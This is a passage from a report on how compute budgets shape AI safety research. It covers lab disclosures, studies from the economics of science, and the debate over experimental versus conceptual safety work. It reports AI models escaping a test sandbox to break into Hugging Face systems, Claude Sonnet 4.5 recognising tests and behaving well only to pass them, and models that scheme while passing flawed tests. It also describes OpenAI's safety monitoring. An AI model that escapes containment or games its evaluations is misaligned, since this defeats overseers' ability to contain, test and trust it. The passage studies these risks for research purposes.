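The departures also don't show how much safety researchers value compute. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products. He said researchers who tried to publish work on risk had felt a chilling effect, and he suspected that many who resigned shared his belief that the company was unprepared for the systems it was close to building. Someone with those concerns might have left even with a full allocation of GPUs. Leike is the clearest case of a researcher who publicly cited compute, and he did so alongside complaints about the company's priorities.

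### What labs disclose about safety compute

Other labs have avoided breaking a compute pledge mainly because they have not made one as prominent. They publish so little about how much compute their safety teams get that it is hard to tell whether those teams are better supplied. The Future of Life Institute sends the companies a detailed survey for each edition of its index, and their answers show how much they are willing to reveal.

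In its 2024 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked how large each company's safety teams were and what percentage of its technical staff worked on them. Starting with the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the institute asked for the number of full-time technical staff on each team focused mainly on safety research. None of these questions were about compute.

| Edition | Numbers the companies gave | Companies that gave no number |
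|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Only xAI and Zhipu AI filled in the survey | OpenAI declined to take part; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to public documents |
| July 2025 | xAI reported three people on one team and one on another | OpenAI described its teams in general terms; Zhipu AI called the matter confidential |
| December 2025 | Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai, reported 20 to 30 | OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams |
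| July 2026 | Z.ai reported more than 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams; Google DeepMind's answer is blank |

The few numbers are hard to compare. Z.ai's total seems to have fallen by half or more in seven months, but its earlier answer covered three teams, including one for general post-training, and its later answer covered only one safety center. That center works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards, so even the later count includes people who may do no long-term research.

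Headcounts are a poor measure of access to GPUs. The Superalignment team would have had the same 25 members with 1 percent of OpenAI's compute as with 20 percent. The institute would learn more by asking companies what share of their research GPU-hours safety researchers used in the past year. Companies would need to adjust for the type of chip and separately report GPU-hours used for product filters and monitoring.

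A lab might refuse to answer for competitive reasons rather than out of embarrassment. If it published both the amount and the share of its research compute that goes to safety, competitors could work out the total. The share alone would reveal much less. Anthropic's September 2026 proposal that the public be able to track how labs allocate compute could lead labs to publish the share, but only if they agree on what counts as safety research.

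Promises of money are easier to check. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation, its associated nonprofit, has initially committed $25 billion to health and to technical solutions for what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year, including support for independent testing and foundational safety research. Outsiders will be able to see whether it does. But the foundation has promised its money to many causes, including curing disease, and none of it guarantees GPUs to a safety team inside the company.

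### How large a fixed share should be

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a much larger commitment in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, calling on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and argued that safety spending should be comparable to spending on AI capabilities.

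A third of a research budget differs from a fifth of a lab's compute in both size and permitted use. Suppose a lab spends $9 billion a year on research compute and $3 billion on its researchers. A fifth of the compute is worth $1.8 billion, and safety researchers can use it only to run models. A third of the whole budget is $4 billion, which a safety team could spend on people, compute or outside grants. A share of money therefore does not favor one kind of research the way a share of GPUs does.

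In practice, the difference shrinks when the sums are this large. At $300,000 a year per researcher, $4 billion would employ more than 13,000 people for a year, far more than work in AI safety. A lab that wanted to spend it all would have to put most of it into compute. Reserving a very large fixed share for safety could therefore push a safety program toward experiments, even if the money came with no conditions.

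The main argument for an earmarked share is that safety research does badly in case-by-case bargaining. A product team can point to revenue, while a safety team often has to argue that its work might prevent something that has not happened. A fixed share also removes the incentive to run experiments just to protect next quarter's allocation, as long as the team can leave GPUs idle without losing them.

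The argument against a fixed share is that the right amount of safety compute depends on how many worthwhile experiments researchers can think of. If a lab's compute grows tenfold in three years, a fixed share grows tenfold too, whether or not the researchers have ten times as many good ideas. A lab also has an incentive to meet its target by relabeling other work as safety. "Safety and ethical use" could include privacy reviews and content filters, just as OpenAI's letter was broad enough to cover almost any safety work at the company.

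A lab could keep GPUs from sitting idle by guaranteeing the safety team a minimum allocation and letting it lend out what it does not need. Other teams would surely borrow the GPUs, but getting them back would be harder. The Superalignment team had trouble getting GPUs that OpenAI had publicly promised to the team's field, so a lending arrangement would need to give the safety team a written right to take its GPUs back without an executive's approval.

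### Safety's place in the queue in 2026

OpenAI gave some safety work priority in the summer of 2026, after two alarming events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, the evidence about Astra's hacking capabilities emerged. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that the models would behave as intended.

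Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes this as a shift of resources toward safety. Many projects involving Astra had to stop until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and the most specific change OpenAI reported was that it moved safety and alignment projects first. For a researcher, starting several weeks before everyone else can be as valuable as extra GPUs. But OpenAI did not say how much compute alignment research received before or after the change.

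The GPUs freed by the pause in work on Astra did not necessarily go to safety research. In the jobs that OpenAI analyzed, training of other classes of model grew by nearly as much as Astra's GPU use fell. Some of that training may have served safety purposes, but the pause does not show that the people who study Astra's risks gained an equal amount of compute.

In 2024, by contrast, executives had been refusing the safety team's requests. One likely reason for the change is that OpenAI now needed the results. Its largest training run could not proceed without stronger evidence of alignment, so everyone who wanted the run to continue had a reason to support the researchers who could provide that evidence, and their work no longer depended on a sponsor like Sutskever.

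This kind of support favors tests that could allow Astra's training to resume, which are urgent for the whole company. A study of how to supervise models several generations ahead would not help training resume. Neither would a conceptual paper on what evidence of alignment should look like, unless its author could turn it into a test before the decision. In effect, the 2026 arrangement put into practice the preference for testing current models that Altman and Brockman had expressed two years earlier.

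### What monitoring costs

The same response produced another 20 percent figure, largely unrelated to the one from 2023. OpenAI expanded the system that monitors its models for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

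OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies widely between workloads. The company requires monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead.

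eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first reports the estimate correctly, but then describes it as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing other models. This overstates the cost. Suppose a cluster has 100 units of compute and spends 40 of them on inference that OpenAI monitors. The monitoring takes another 8 units, or 8 percent of the cluster, and the remaining 52 units are free for other work. Even a cluster devoted entirely to monitored inference would spend only a sixth of its compute on monitoring, because every 100 units of work require 20 more.

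Monitoring is also different from a research budget, even though both use GPUs for safety. Researchers can spend a research budget on open questions they choose, while monitoring applies existing methods to whatever the company's models are doing. Safety researchers cannot divert monitoring GPUs to a new idea without leaving some activity unwatched. The amount of compute used for monitoring depends on how much the company runs its models, so it can grow without any increase in compute for research.

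Suppose that a lab's total compute doubles in a year, its monitored inference triples and its safety research does not grow at all.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Monitored inference | 300 | 900 |
| Monitoring, at 20% of that inference | 60 | 180 |
| Safety research | 20 | 20 |
| Safety research as a share of the total | 2% | 1% |
| Monitoring and research as a share of the total | 8% | 10% |

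A lab that reported only the combined figure could announce that safety's share had risen from 8 to 10 percent, although the share for research had halved. The combined figure can also mislead in the other direction. If engineers made monitoring twice as efficient, it would need 90 units next year instead of 180, and the combined share would be 5.5 percent. The lab would appear to care less about safety, although it would be just as safe. OpenAI's 2024 letter could easily cause this confusion, because its commitment to safety efforts across the company might include monitoring.

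Safety research and monitoring help each other. Researchers have to invent detectors before a lab can run them, and the alerts give researchers real examples of misbehavior, which are hard to create in artificial tests. An alignment team might reasonably prefer a month of records from a well-monitored model to a month of extra GPU time.

But monitoring also increases the inference that some safety experiments need. To test whether a frontier model will misuse its tools, a researcher has to run it with tools, and OpenAI's rules require monitoring for such an evaluation. If the monitoring comes out of the project's own allocation, a budget of 120 units leaves only 100 for the experiment, while a threat analysis written without running a model uses none of the allocation.

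## Studies of how funding and equipment change what scientists work on

That difference in cost affects which projects researchers choose only if they respond to it. Economists have measured such responses among biologists and medical researchers, whose job offers and grants are better documented than a lab's GPU allocations. Studies of computing power mostly compare institutions and topics, and few follow individual researchers.

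### Whether scientists accept less pay for freedom or equipment

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested whether employers that let scientists publish and pursue their own research can pay them less. The best scientists often get both freedom and high pay, so Stern compared different job offers made to the same person. The data come from a survey, run from June 1998 to June 1999, of biologists with doctorates, most of whom were finishing temporary research posts. The main sample has 166 offers to 66 people, with an average salary of about $62,000.

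When Stern pooled everyone's offers, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3 percent more than jobs that did not, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less. The table converts Stern's estimates to percentages. The last column also adjusts for other parts of the offer, such as stock options and promotion prospects.

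| Feature of the offer | Salary, compared with the same person's other offers | Same comparison without academic jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to publish | 24% lower | 13% lower |
| Permission to continue current research | 22% lower | Not reported |
| Incentives to publish, per step on a five-point scale | 7% lower | 5% lower |
| Access to advanced equipment, per step on a five-point scale | 11% higher | No clear difference |

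Biologists accepted lower salaries for the freedom to publish and to continue their own projects, but not for better equipment. Offers with better equipment appeared to pay more, probably because universities pay less and have older instruments, since the difference disappears when academic offers are excluded. If GPUs are like laboratory instruments, AI labs should not expect researchers to accept lower salaries in exchange for them. However, a GPU allocation that lets a researcher pursue a personal agenda is closer to the freedoms for which biologists did accept lower salaries.

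The sample is small, and over 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate for publishing depends on about ten offers that did not. When Stern adjusts for the type of employer, the discount for continuing current research shrinks to about 10 percent and is no longer statistically clear. Candidates also rated most offers highly for equipment, which leaves little variation to study. Biologists in 1998 did not face a shortage like the one for GPUs, where one employer might offer a thousand times as many as another.

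The labor market is different too. Stern's biologists had offers from established companies, startups, hospitals, universities and government laboratories. A safety researcher who wants to train or modify a frontier model can choose among only a few companies. With so few employers, competition may not produce a standard discount, and what a researcher gives up could depend mainly on how well each side bargains.

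Averages also hide large differences in how much scientists value publishing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up without extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also required higher pay in jobs that allowed them to publish.

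Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need from hypothetical companies that differed only in their publishing rules. The scientists' reasons for wanting to publish helped predict how much those rules changed the salary they asked for. A scientist who publishes to build a reputation may accept less pay now and ask for more later, or leave. Researchers' reasons for wanting compute could matter in the same way. A researcher who wants GPUs to answer a question about deception in models may stay until the question is settled, while one who wants them to produce a famous paper has a stronger reason to leave once it is published.

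Both surveys asked about hypothetical jobs, so respondents gave up nothing real by choosing one over another. But this type of survey would work well for studying safety researchers, because it does not require many of them to have received several real job offers.

### How much money it takes to change a topic

A scientist who would accept a lower salary for compute may not change projects to get it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how readily scientists change topics for money, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. Most applicants propose their own topics, but the NIH also calls for research on particular subjects and sets money aside for it. Scientists can compete for that money by moving toward those subjects.

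Myers used software to compare the wording of each funding call with each scientist's earlier publications, giving more weight to rare terms that appeared in both. Among the 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, about one in 1,800 resulted in an application. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying changed with the money on offer and with how far the call was from the scientist's past work, adjusting for how many competitors the scientist could expect.

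A shift of one standard deviation in topic required a fourfold increase in expected funding. In the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the shift "a qualitatively small difference". An example in the paper's appendix starts with a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same species. One standard deviation further away is a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, though most outsiders would call all three projects the same kind of work.

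*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020), a summary of the study, stresses that a scientist's past work mattered much more than the size of the grant. Being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a grant call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Many scientists who did change topics returned to their main interests when the grant ended, according to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019).

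These results suggest that a larger GPU budget would rarely turn an established conceptual researcher into an experimenter. However, Myers may overstate how hard it is to get scientists to change topics. NIH staff said they often used the calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and those gaps may exist because scientists dislike the topics. If so, some of the extra money compensates scientists for working on an unattractive topic, and a call for popular work equally far from their current work would need to offer less.

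In some respects, changing topics is also easier in AI safety than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a laboratory that changes direction may have to buy new equipment. A safety lab can use the same GPUs for an interpretability study one month and a test of oversight the next. Coding agents reduce the other main obstacle, the need to learn new skills. A theorist who could not have set up a training run in 2022 can now ask an agent to write the code, although judging whether the experiment means anything still takes experience.

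The difference in resources between projects can also be far larger than fourfold, because conceptual work needs almost no GPUs. But an NIH grant pays for staff and supplies as well as equipment, while a GPU allocation provides only computation. The allocation should therefore have to be worth more than the grant to get a scientist to make the same change of topic.

Myers's result leaves more room for compute to influence people with little past work tying them to a topic. Safety is a young field, and programs such as the Anthropic Fellows recruit people from outside it. A newcomer who spends four months on experiments finishes with experimental skills, a paper and a mentor in that area. If changing direction later is as costly as Myers estimates, the newcomer's first GPU budget could shape their choice of projects for years, even if it was too small to tempt an established researcher.

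### Long-term funding and the freedom to fail

Funders can also change what scientists study by changing the conditions attached to the money. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists who depended on ordinary NIH grants. HHMI generally gave its investigators five years of funding, let them change projects freely and usually renewed them at least once. Those it dropped kept their funding for another two years while they looked for other support. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, covered a specific project and was hard to renew after a failure.

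The paper opens with an example of research that the stricter system can discourage. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that extended his earlier work but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success. The NIH funded the grant and advised him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. He could do this only because the grant money was flexible in practice, and he expected to lose it if the project failed. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize.

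Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young scientists in the same fields. Dropping people with no close counterpart left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prizewinners. The researchers then compared how each group's output changed, giving more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI investigators before the appointment.

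Appointment as an HHMI investigator raised the number of papers scientists published by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1 percent. Investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before the appointment. They worked on newer subjects, and the keywords on their papers overlapped about 10 percent less with those on their earlier work. One would expect more failures as well as more successes from people taking larger risks. If HHMI had simply picked rising stars, there would be no obvious reason for their worst papers to get worse.

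The closest equivalent in an AI lab would be a five-year GPU allocation that does not depend on recent results or use. OpenAI's quarterly rounds, as Kahn described them, are much shorter than even an NIH grant. In the study, HHMI investigators did no better than the comparison group for about three years after appointment, and their output exceeded the group's only after four or five. OpenAI's Superalignment team existed for ten months, which would have been too short a time to judge most of the scientists in this study.

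HHMI investigators also received more money, so the conditions may not explain the whole effect. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators did not publish more papers per dollar. Selection may also explain part of the effect, because HHMI appointed people whom their universities had nominated, and its judges may have recognized scientists who were about to try something new. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and expresses doubt that the model would work beyond a narrow elite.

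A small group of highly motivated safety researchers may resemble the elite scientists HHMI funds more than the average scientist, which is a reason to apply the result to them. A harder problem is that HHMI's freedom made research more exploratory without necessarily making it less expensive. A safety researcher with a guaranteed budget might write a threat analysis that would have looked unproductive at the next review, or might run an even larger experiment that no manager would have approved. The study supports long, unconditional funding as a way to encourage risk, but it can't be used to predict which kind of safety research would gain.

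### The compute divide

Computing power in AI research has become so unequal that academics speak of a "compute divide," a term Ahmed and Wahed introduced in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). According to a summary in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), they analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences and found a widening gap between large firms and less prestigious universities, which they attributed to unequal access to computing power.

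Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured the gap in computing power between academia and industry. Among 650 notable models, they counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter for computing power among models of its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In a separate sample of 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did.

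They also examined research topics, which bear more directly on what researchers choose to do. They counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, which included about 1.2 million publications. When these terms became 10 percent more common in a subfield, the share of its papers written only by academics fell by 1.73 percent. In language modeling, it fell by 2.76 percent.

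Many academics switched to experiments on finished models that companies had released, which take far less compute than training new ones. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 percent of the conference's papers. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a company can steer outside research by choosing which models to release. The shift to released models suggests that safety researchers who lose access to GPUs may turn to smaller experiments on open models before they turn to theory.

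The topic data cannot show whether compute led any researcher to change topics. Companies may enter a subfield because it is profitable and bring their GPUs with them, which would lower the academic share even if every academic kept the same topic. Counting words in abstracts is also a rough way to measure compute, since authors may mention scale more often when it becomes fashionable.

Another possible explanation is sorting, meaning that compute attracts researchers who already want to use it. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred jobs in industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred academic careers. In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), many researchers who had left universities for companies said that the type of research they did had not fundamentally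 changed. People may not notice gradual changes in their own work, and the interviews took place before large language models made the gap in compute so wide. Still, their answers are consistent with sorting.

If the same is true in safety, the mix of research at a lab is weak evidence of how its GPUs affect any one person. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving academics publicly funded compute for research that industry is likely to neglect, including safety and interpretability. That would make the field less dependent on a few employers.

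### Why some ideas suit the available hardware

Hardware can influence what researchers work on even if nobody treats it as a perk. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, although other ideas may be as good or better. Hooker gives examples from the early history of computing, when good ideas looked like failures because the machines of the time could not run them well.

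Neural networks, the type of program behind today's language models, benefited in this way from GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes how GPUs helped them take off with AlexNet, an image-recognition system. The paper counts this as a benefit of the lottery because researchers concentrated on an approach they could pursue immediately. It also warns that chips designed for transformers, the most common kind of language model, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might turn out better but lacks efficient hardware.

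Hooker's argument makes it harder to tell distortion from productivity. Researchers can judge a method's productivity only from the results they have, and they have more results for methods that suit the hardware. Suppose two methods for detecting deception would be equally good after the same amount of testing. One runs easily on GPUs, so researchers test it 50 times and improve it, while they test the other twice and abandon it. A reviewer who then compares the two in good faith will prefer the first.

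The discussion of economic theory suggested having reviewers compare projects, which could repeat this error. Reviewers who compare a polished experimental method with an undeveloped conceptual one are judging how much has already been invested in each, as well as how promising it is. A lab could reduce the problem by asking what each method would probably achieve with another year of work, although nobody can answer that reliably.

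Hooker's argument applies only partly to conceptual research, because it concerns ideas that need different hardware, and most threat analysis needs no special hardware. Better hardware can still put threat analysis at a disadvantage by making competing work faster and more impressive. Hooker expects some research directions to advance quickly while others face more obstacles.

Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which helps create a market for that hardware. A large chipmaker might respond to demand from thousands of language researchers, but it has little reason to design a chip for the much smaller number who work on safety. Safety researchers will mostly have to use whatever the companies training large models buy.

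### What AI researchers say limits them

Surveys are more direct because they ask researchers what holds them back. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about their use of compute and how much it constrained them. The survey ran in June and July 2022, according to *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET's published questionnaire and code. The results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT and agents that could use hundreds of dollars of inference a day.

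*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 500 responses to the survey. Researchers were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about compute, and academics differed little from people in industry. That similarity is surprising given the fivefold gap in hardware that Besiroglu and colleagues found. One explanation is that people adapt their ambitions to their resources. An academic who has stopped considering large training runs may feel less short of GPUs than an industry researcher who has five times as many.

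Another survey result fits this explanation. *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that over three quarters of researchers named insufficient computing power as a reason for revising projects. Compute can therefore change how researchers carry out a project even when they consider the shortage of talent more serious. Asking them only about their biggest obstacle would miss this effect, along with any projects they never proposed.

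The same summary reports that 59 percent of respondents thought compute was the main driver of AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40 percent expected it to be the main driver over the next one. Many expected algorithms to matter more. CSET warned that self-interest could affect such predictions, since researchers produce algorithms and would like them to be important.

The answers could easily differ for safety researchers in 2026. A conceptual researcher may still name talent or good ideas as the main limit. A researcher at a frontier lab who has agents that can prepare ten experiments a day, but enough GPUs to run only two, would probably name compute. A new survey would need to report these groups separately and ask each person which projects they had considered and dropped.

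### Measuring the effect among safety researchers

None of these studies sampled AI safety researchers as a group, and none measured how access to compute changes their choice of projects. The publication estimate that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited roughly indicates the field's size, but not its split between compute-heavy and conceptual work. Any figure for the effect on safety researchers is therefore an extrapolation from biologists or AI researchers in general.

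The size of the field makes a direct measurement difficult. Suppose a study gives two equal groups of researchers different amounts of compute and records the share of their time that they spend on experiments. Suppose also that this share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d points, at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

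2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / d²

people. A study could detect the 19-point shift in the worked example from economic theory with 18 people in each group. To detect a difference of 8 points, it would need 98.

The Superalignment team was too small for either study. The Anthropic Fellows program has had barely enough participants for the larger study, even if every fellow worked on safety. Comparing whole labs would not solve the problem, because everyone at a lab works under the same budget rules and leaders. Comparing 100 researchers at one lab with 100 at another is therefore closer to comparing two cases than 200.

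Randomly assigning compute to individual fellows avoids this difficulty, but fellows are mostly newcomers. If Myers is right that scientists stay on their topics because of their past work, newcomers will respond more to compute than established researchers do. A large effect among fellows would then be better evidence of how the field will develop than of what its current members would do with more GPUs.

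## The argument over compute-heavy and conceptual safety work

Measuring how compute changes safety researchers' choices would not show whether the change is good, because that depends on the value of the work they gave up. Safety researchers have argued about that for years. Some of their arguments are about value, meaning which research would do most to prevent harm from AI. Others are about selection, meaning which research attracts money, jobs and attention, whatever its value. Experiments may be worth running even if the field favors them for bad reasons.

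### Why experimenters want frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the case for experiments. It argues that science seldom progresses quickly without close contact with what it studies, and that people who reason about AI without that contact are likely to fixate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic still saw a place for theory, which it expected good experiments to improve.

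Anthropic gave four reasons to study frontier models, the most capable ones available, rather than only small ones. The worst dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers also need to learn how methods change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be dangerous, only work on them could prove it.

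*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an episode from that year that supports the first reason. Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misbehavior. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that represented its awareness of being tested, subtracted it and ran the tests again. The rate of misbehavior rose to about 8 percent. Researchers could not have found this problem in a model too weak to recognize a test.

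Some evidence also suggests that methods need to be tested at scale. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that a training method that worked well on small open models produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, although the company tried only one method.

Both cases show that researchers need access to frontier models, which is different from needing a lot of GPUs. Subtracting a pattern from Sonnet's activity requires running a finished model, not training a new one. It probably took Anthropic little compute, but an outsider without access to the model's internals could not have done it with even the largest budget. The argument for a large allocation is stronger when the experiment is a big training run. For instance, if ordinary training produced deceptive models, researchers would have to train many models in different ways to find out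 how to avoid it.

Anthropic also had a stake in the argument, since it cited the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for its existence. A lab founded on that belief will tend to hire people who share it, which would explain an experimental safety team whether or not the belief is correct.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (February 2026), OpenAI says that labs are well placed to do work that depends on frontier models and significant compute, while independent researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any lab's plans. The company gave $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, about what 50 median OpenAI researchers would use in inference in a year at August 2026 rates.

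OpenAI values conceptual work highly, because outside ideas would matter most if today's methods stopped working on more capable models. Its reasoning is about who should do that work. A lab could accept this reasoning and employ no conceptual researchers. It would then look as if access to GPUs had drawn the lab's safety team away from conceptual work, when the lab had chosen to leave that work to others.

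### Turning compute into researchers

OpenAI's Superalignment plan included a more ambitious reason to want compute. If a lab had a working automated alignment researcher, it could produce more safety research by using more GPUs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though that system would not work only on safety.

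Leike, now at Anthropic, updated the argument in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He thinks aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that people don't have to do it themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People could check a human-level system's work because they could still read and understand it. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic and reading most of the experiment transcripts.

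Leike also mentions an informal poll of Anthropic's alignment managers, taken around November 2025. They were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, the managers valued the tools at $30,000 to $75,000 a year per team member. Managers usually gain standing from having more staff, so their answers suggest that they wanted the tools mainly to help with the work.

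The value of automated research depends on what limits progress now. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the limit is a shortage of researchers, because Anthropic has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If they are right, agents that can do some of that work are very valuable. But the shortage is also a reason to choose carefully which directions researchers pursue, and agents are weakest at that kind of choice.

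Researchers call a task "crisp" if experts can readily agree on whether an answer is right, as with a proof or a piece of code, and "fuzzy" if they can't. Leike concedes that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve its supervision of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. But he argues that many parts of alignment research already have a usable score, and that agents could try a great many ideas and keep the ones that work. He adds that decisions about what is worth studying, which researchers call taste, take up only a very small fraction of a team's time.

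The last reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose a project takes 5 hours of judgment and 95 hours of engineering, and agents make the engineering 20 times faster. The project then takes 9.75 hours, more than half of them spent on judgment. The team can finish about ten times as many projects, but they will be poor projects if its judgment is poor. Anthropic's 2026 study suggests that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste, and that evaluating the results would then be the bottleneck. That may be true where a score is available, but choosing what to score is still a conceptual problem.

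### When more experiments do not help

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pioneered the theory of alignment, has long argued that most current research does not address the main difficulty. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, one of its leaders, described a "sharp left turn" at which an AI system's abilities suddenly begin to work across many new areas while its alignment does not. Many safety properties that researchers had established would then break. Experiments on systems before the turn could all succeed and still provide little evidence about systems after it.

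Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, stresses the lack of second chances in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He suggests that people might solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. His example is a simple mathematical function that made neural networks much easier to train but took researchers decades to discover and adopt. The delay was harmless because a badly trained network did no damage. The example is mainly an argument for having more time rather than for doing conceptual work, since theory didn't produce the function quickly either.

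Anthropic made a related concession in its 2023 statement, warning that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until AI systems become very powerful.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a more exact version of the problem. It considers a lab that has to estimate whether its next model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The lab can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to cause a disaster, so it has to combine the results of indirect tests into one estimate. If the tests share a wrong assumption, they can all be wrong together.

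Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is scheming. It runs five tests. A harmless model always passes, and a scheming model has a 20 percent chance of passing each one. If the errors are independent, a scheming model has a 0.032 percent chance (0.2⁵) of passing all five. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the tests share a flaw, such as being recognizable as tests, that lets any scheming model pass them all.

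| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Before testing | 20% |
| Passes 5 tests with independent errors | 0.008% |
| Passes 5 tests with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | 2.4% |
| Passes 50 tests with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | 2.4% |
| Passes 5 tests with a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 0.26% |

Ten times as much testing barely reduces the risk here, while work that makes a shared flaw less likely cuts it by about 90%. This argument is about the value of the work, and it holds even if researchers' incentives are perfect. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make the problem worse, because agents with the same weights and training will tend to make the same mistakes. Training agents on human approval also concentrates their errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

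However, the person who finds the flaw doesn't have to be a theorist. Anthropic's researchers exposed a shared flaw of this kind, Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, by experimenting on the model. The example favors work on whether tests measure the right thing. Some of that work requires a frontier model, and some requires only thought.

### Wentworth's account of what the field rewards

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes the best-known argument about selection in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares the field to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth assumes that most safety researchers work on easy problems instead of important ones, refers readers elsewhere for the evidence, and tries to explain how this happened.

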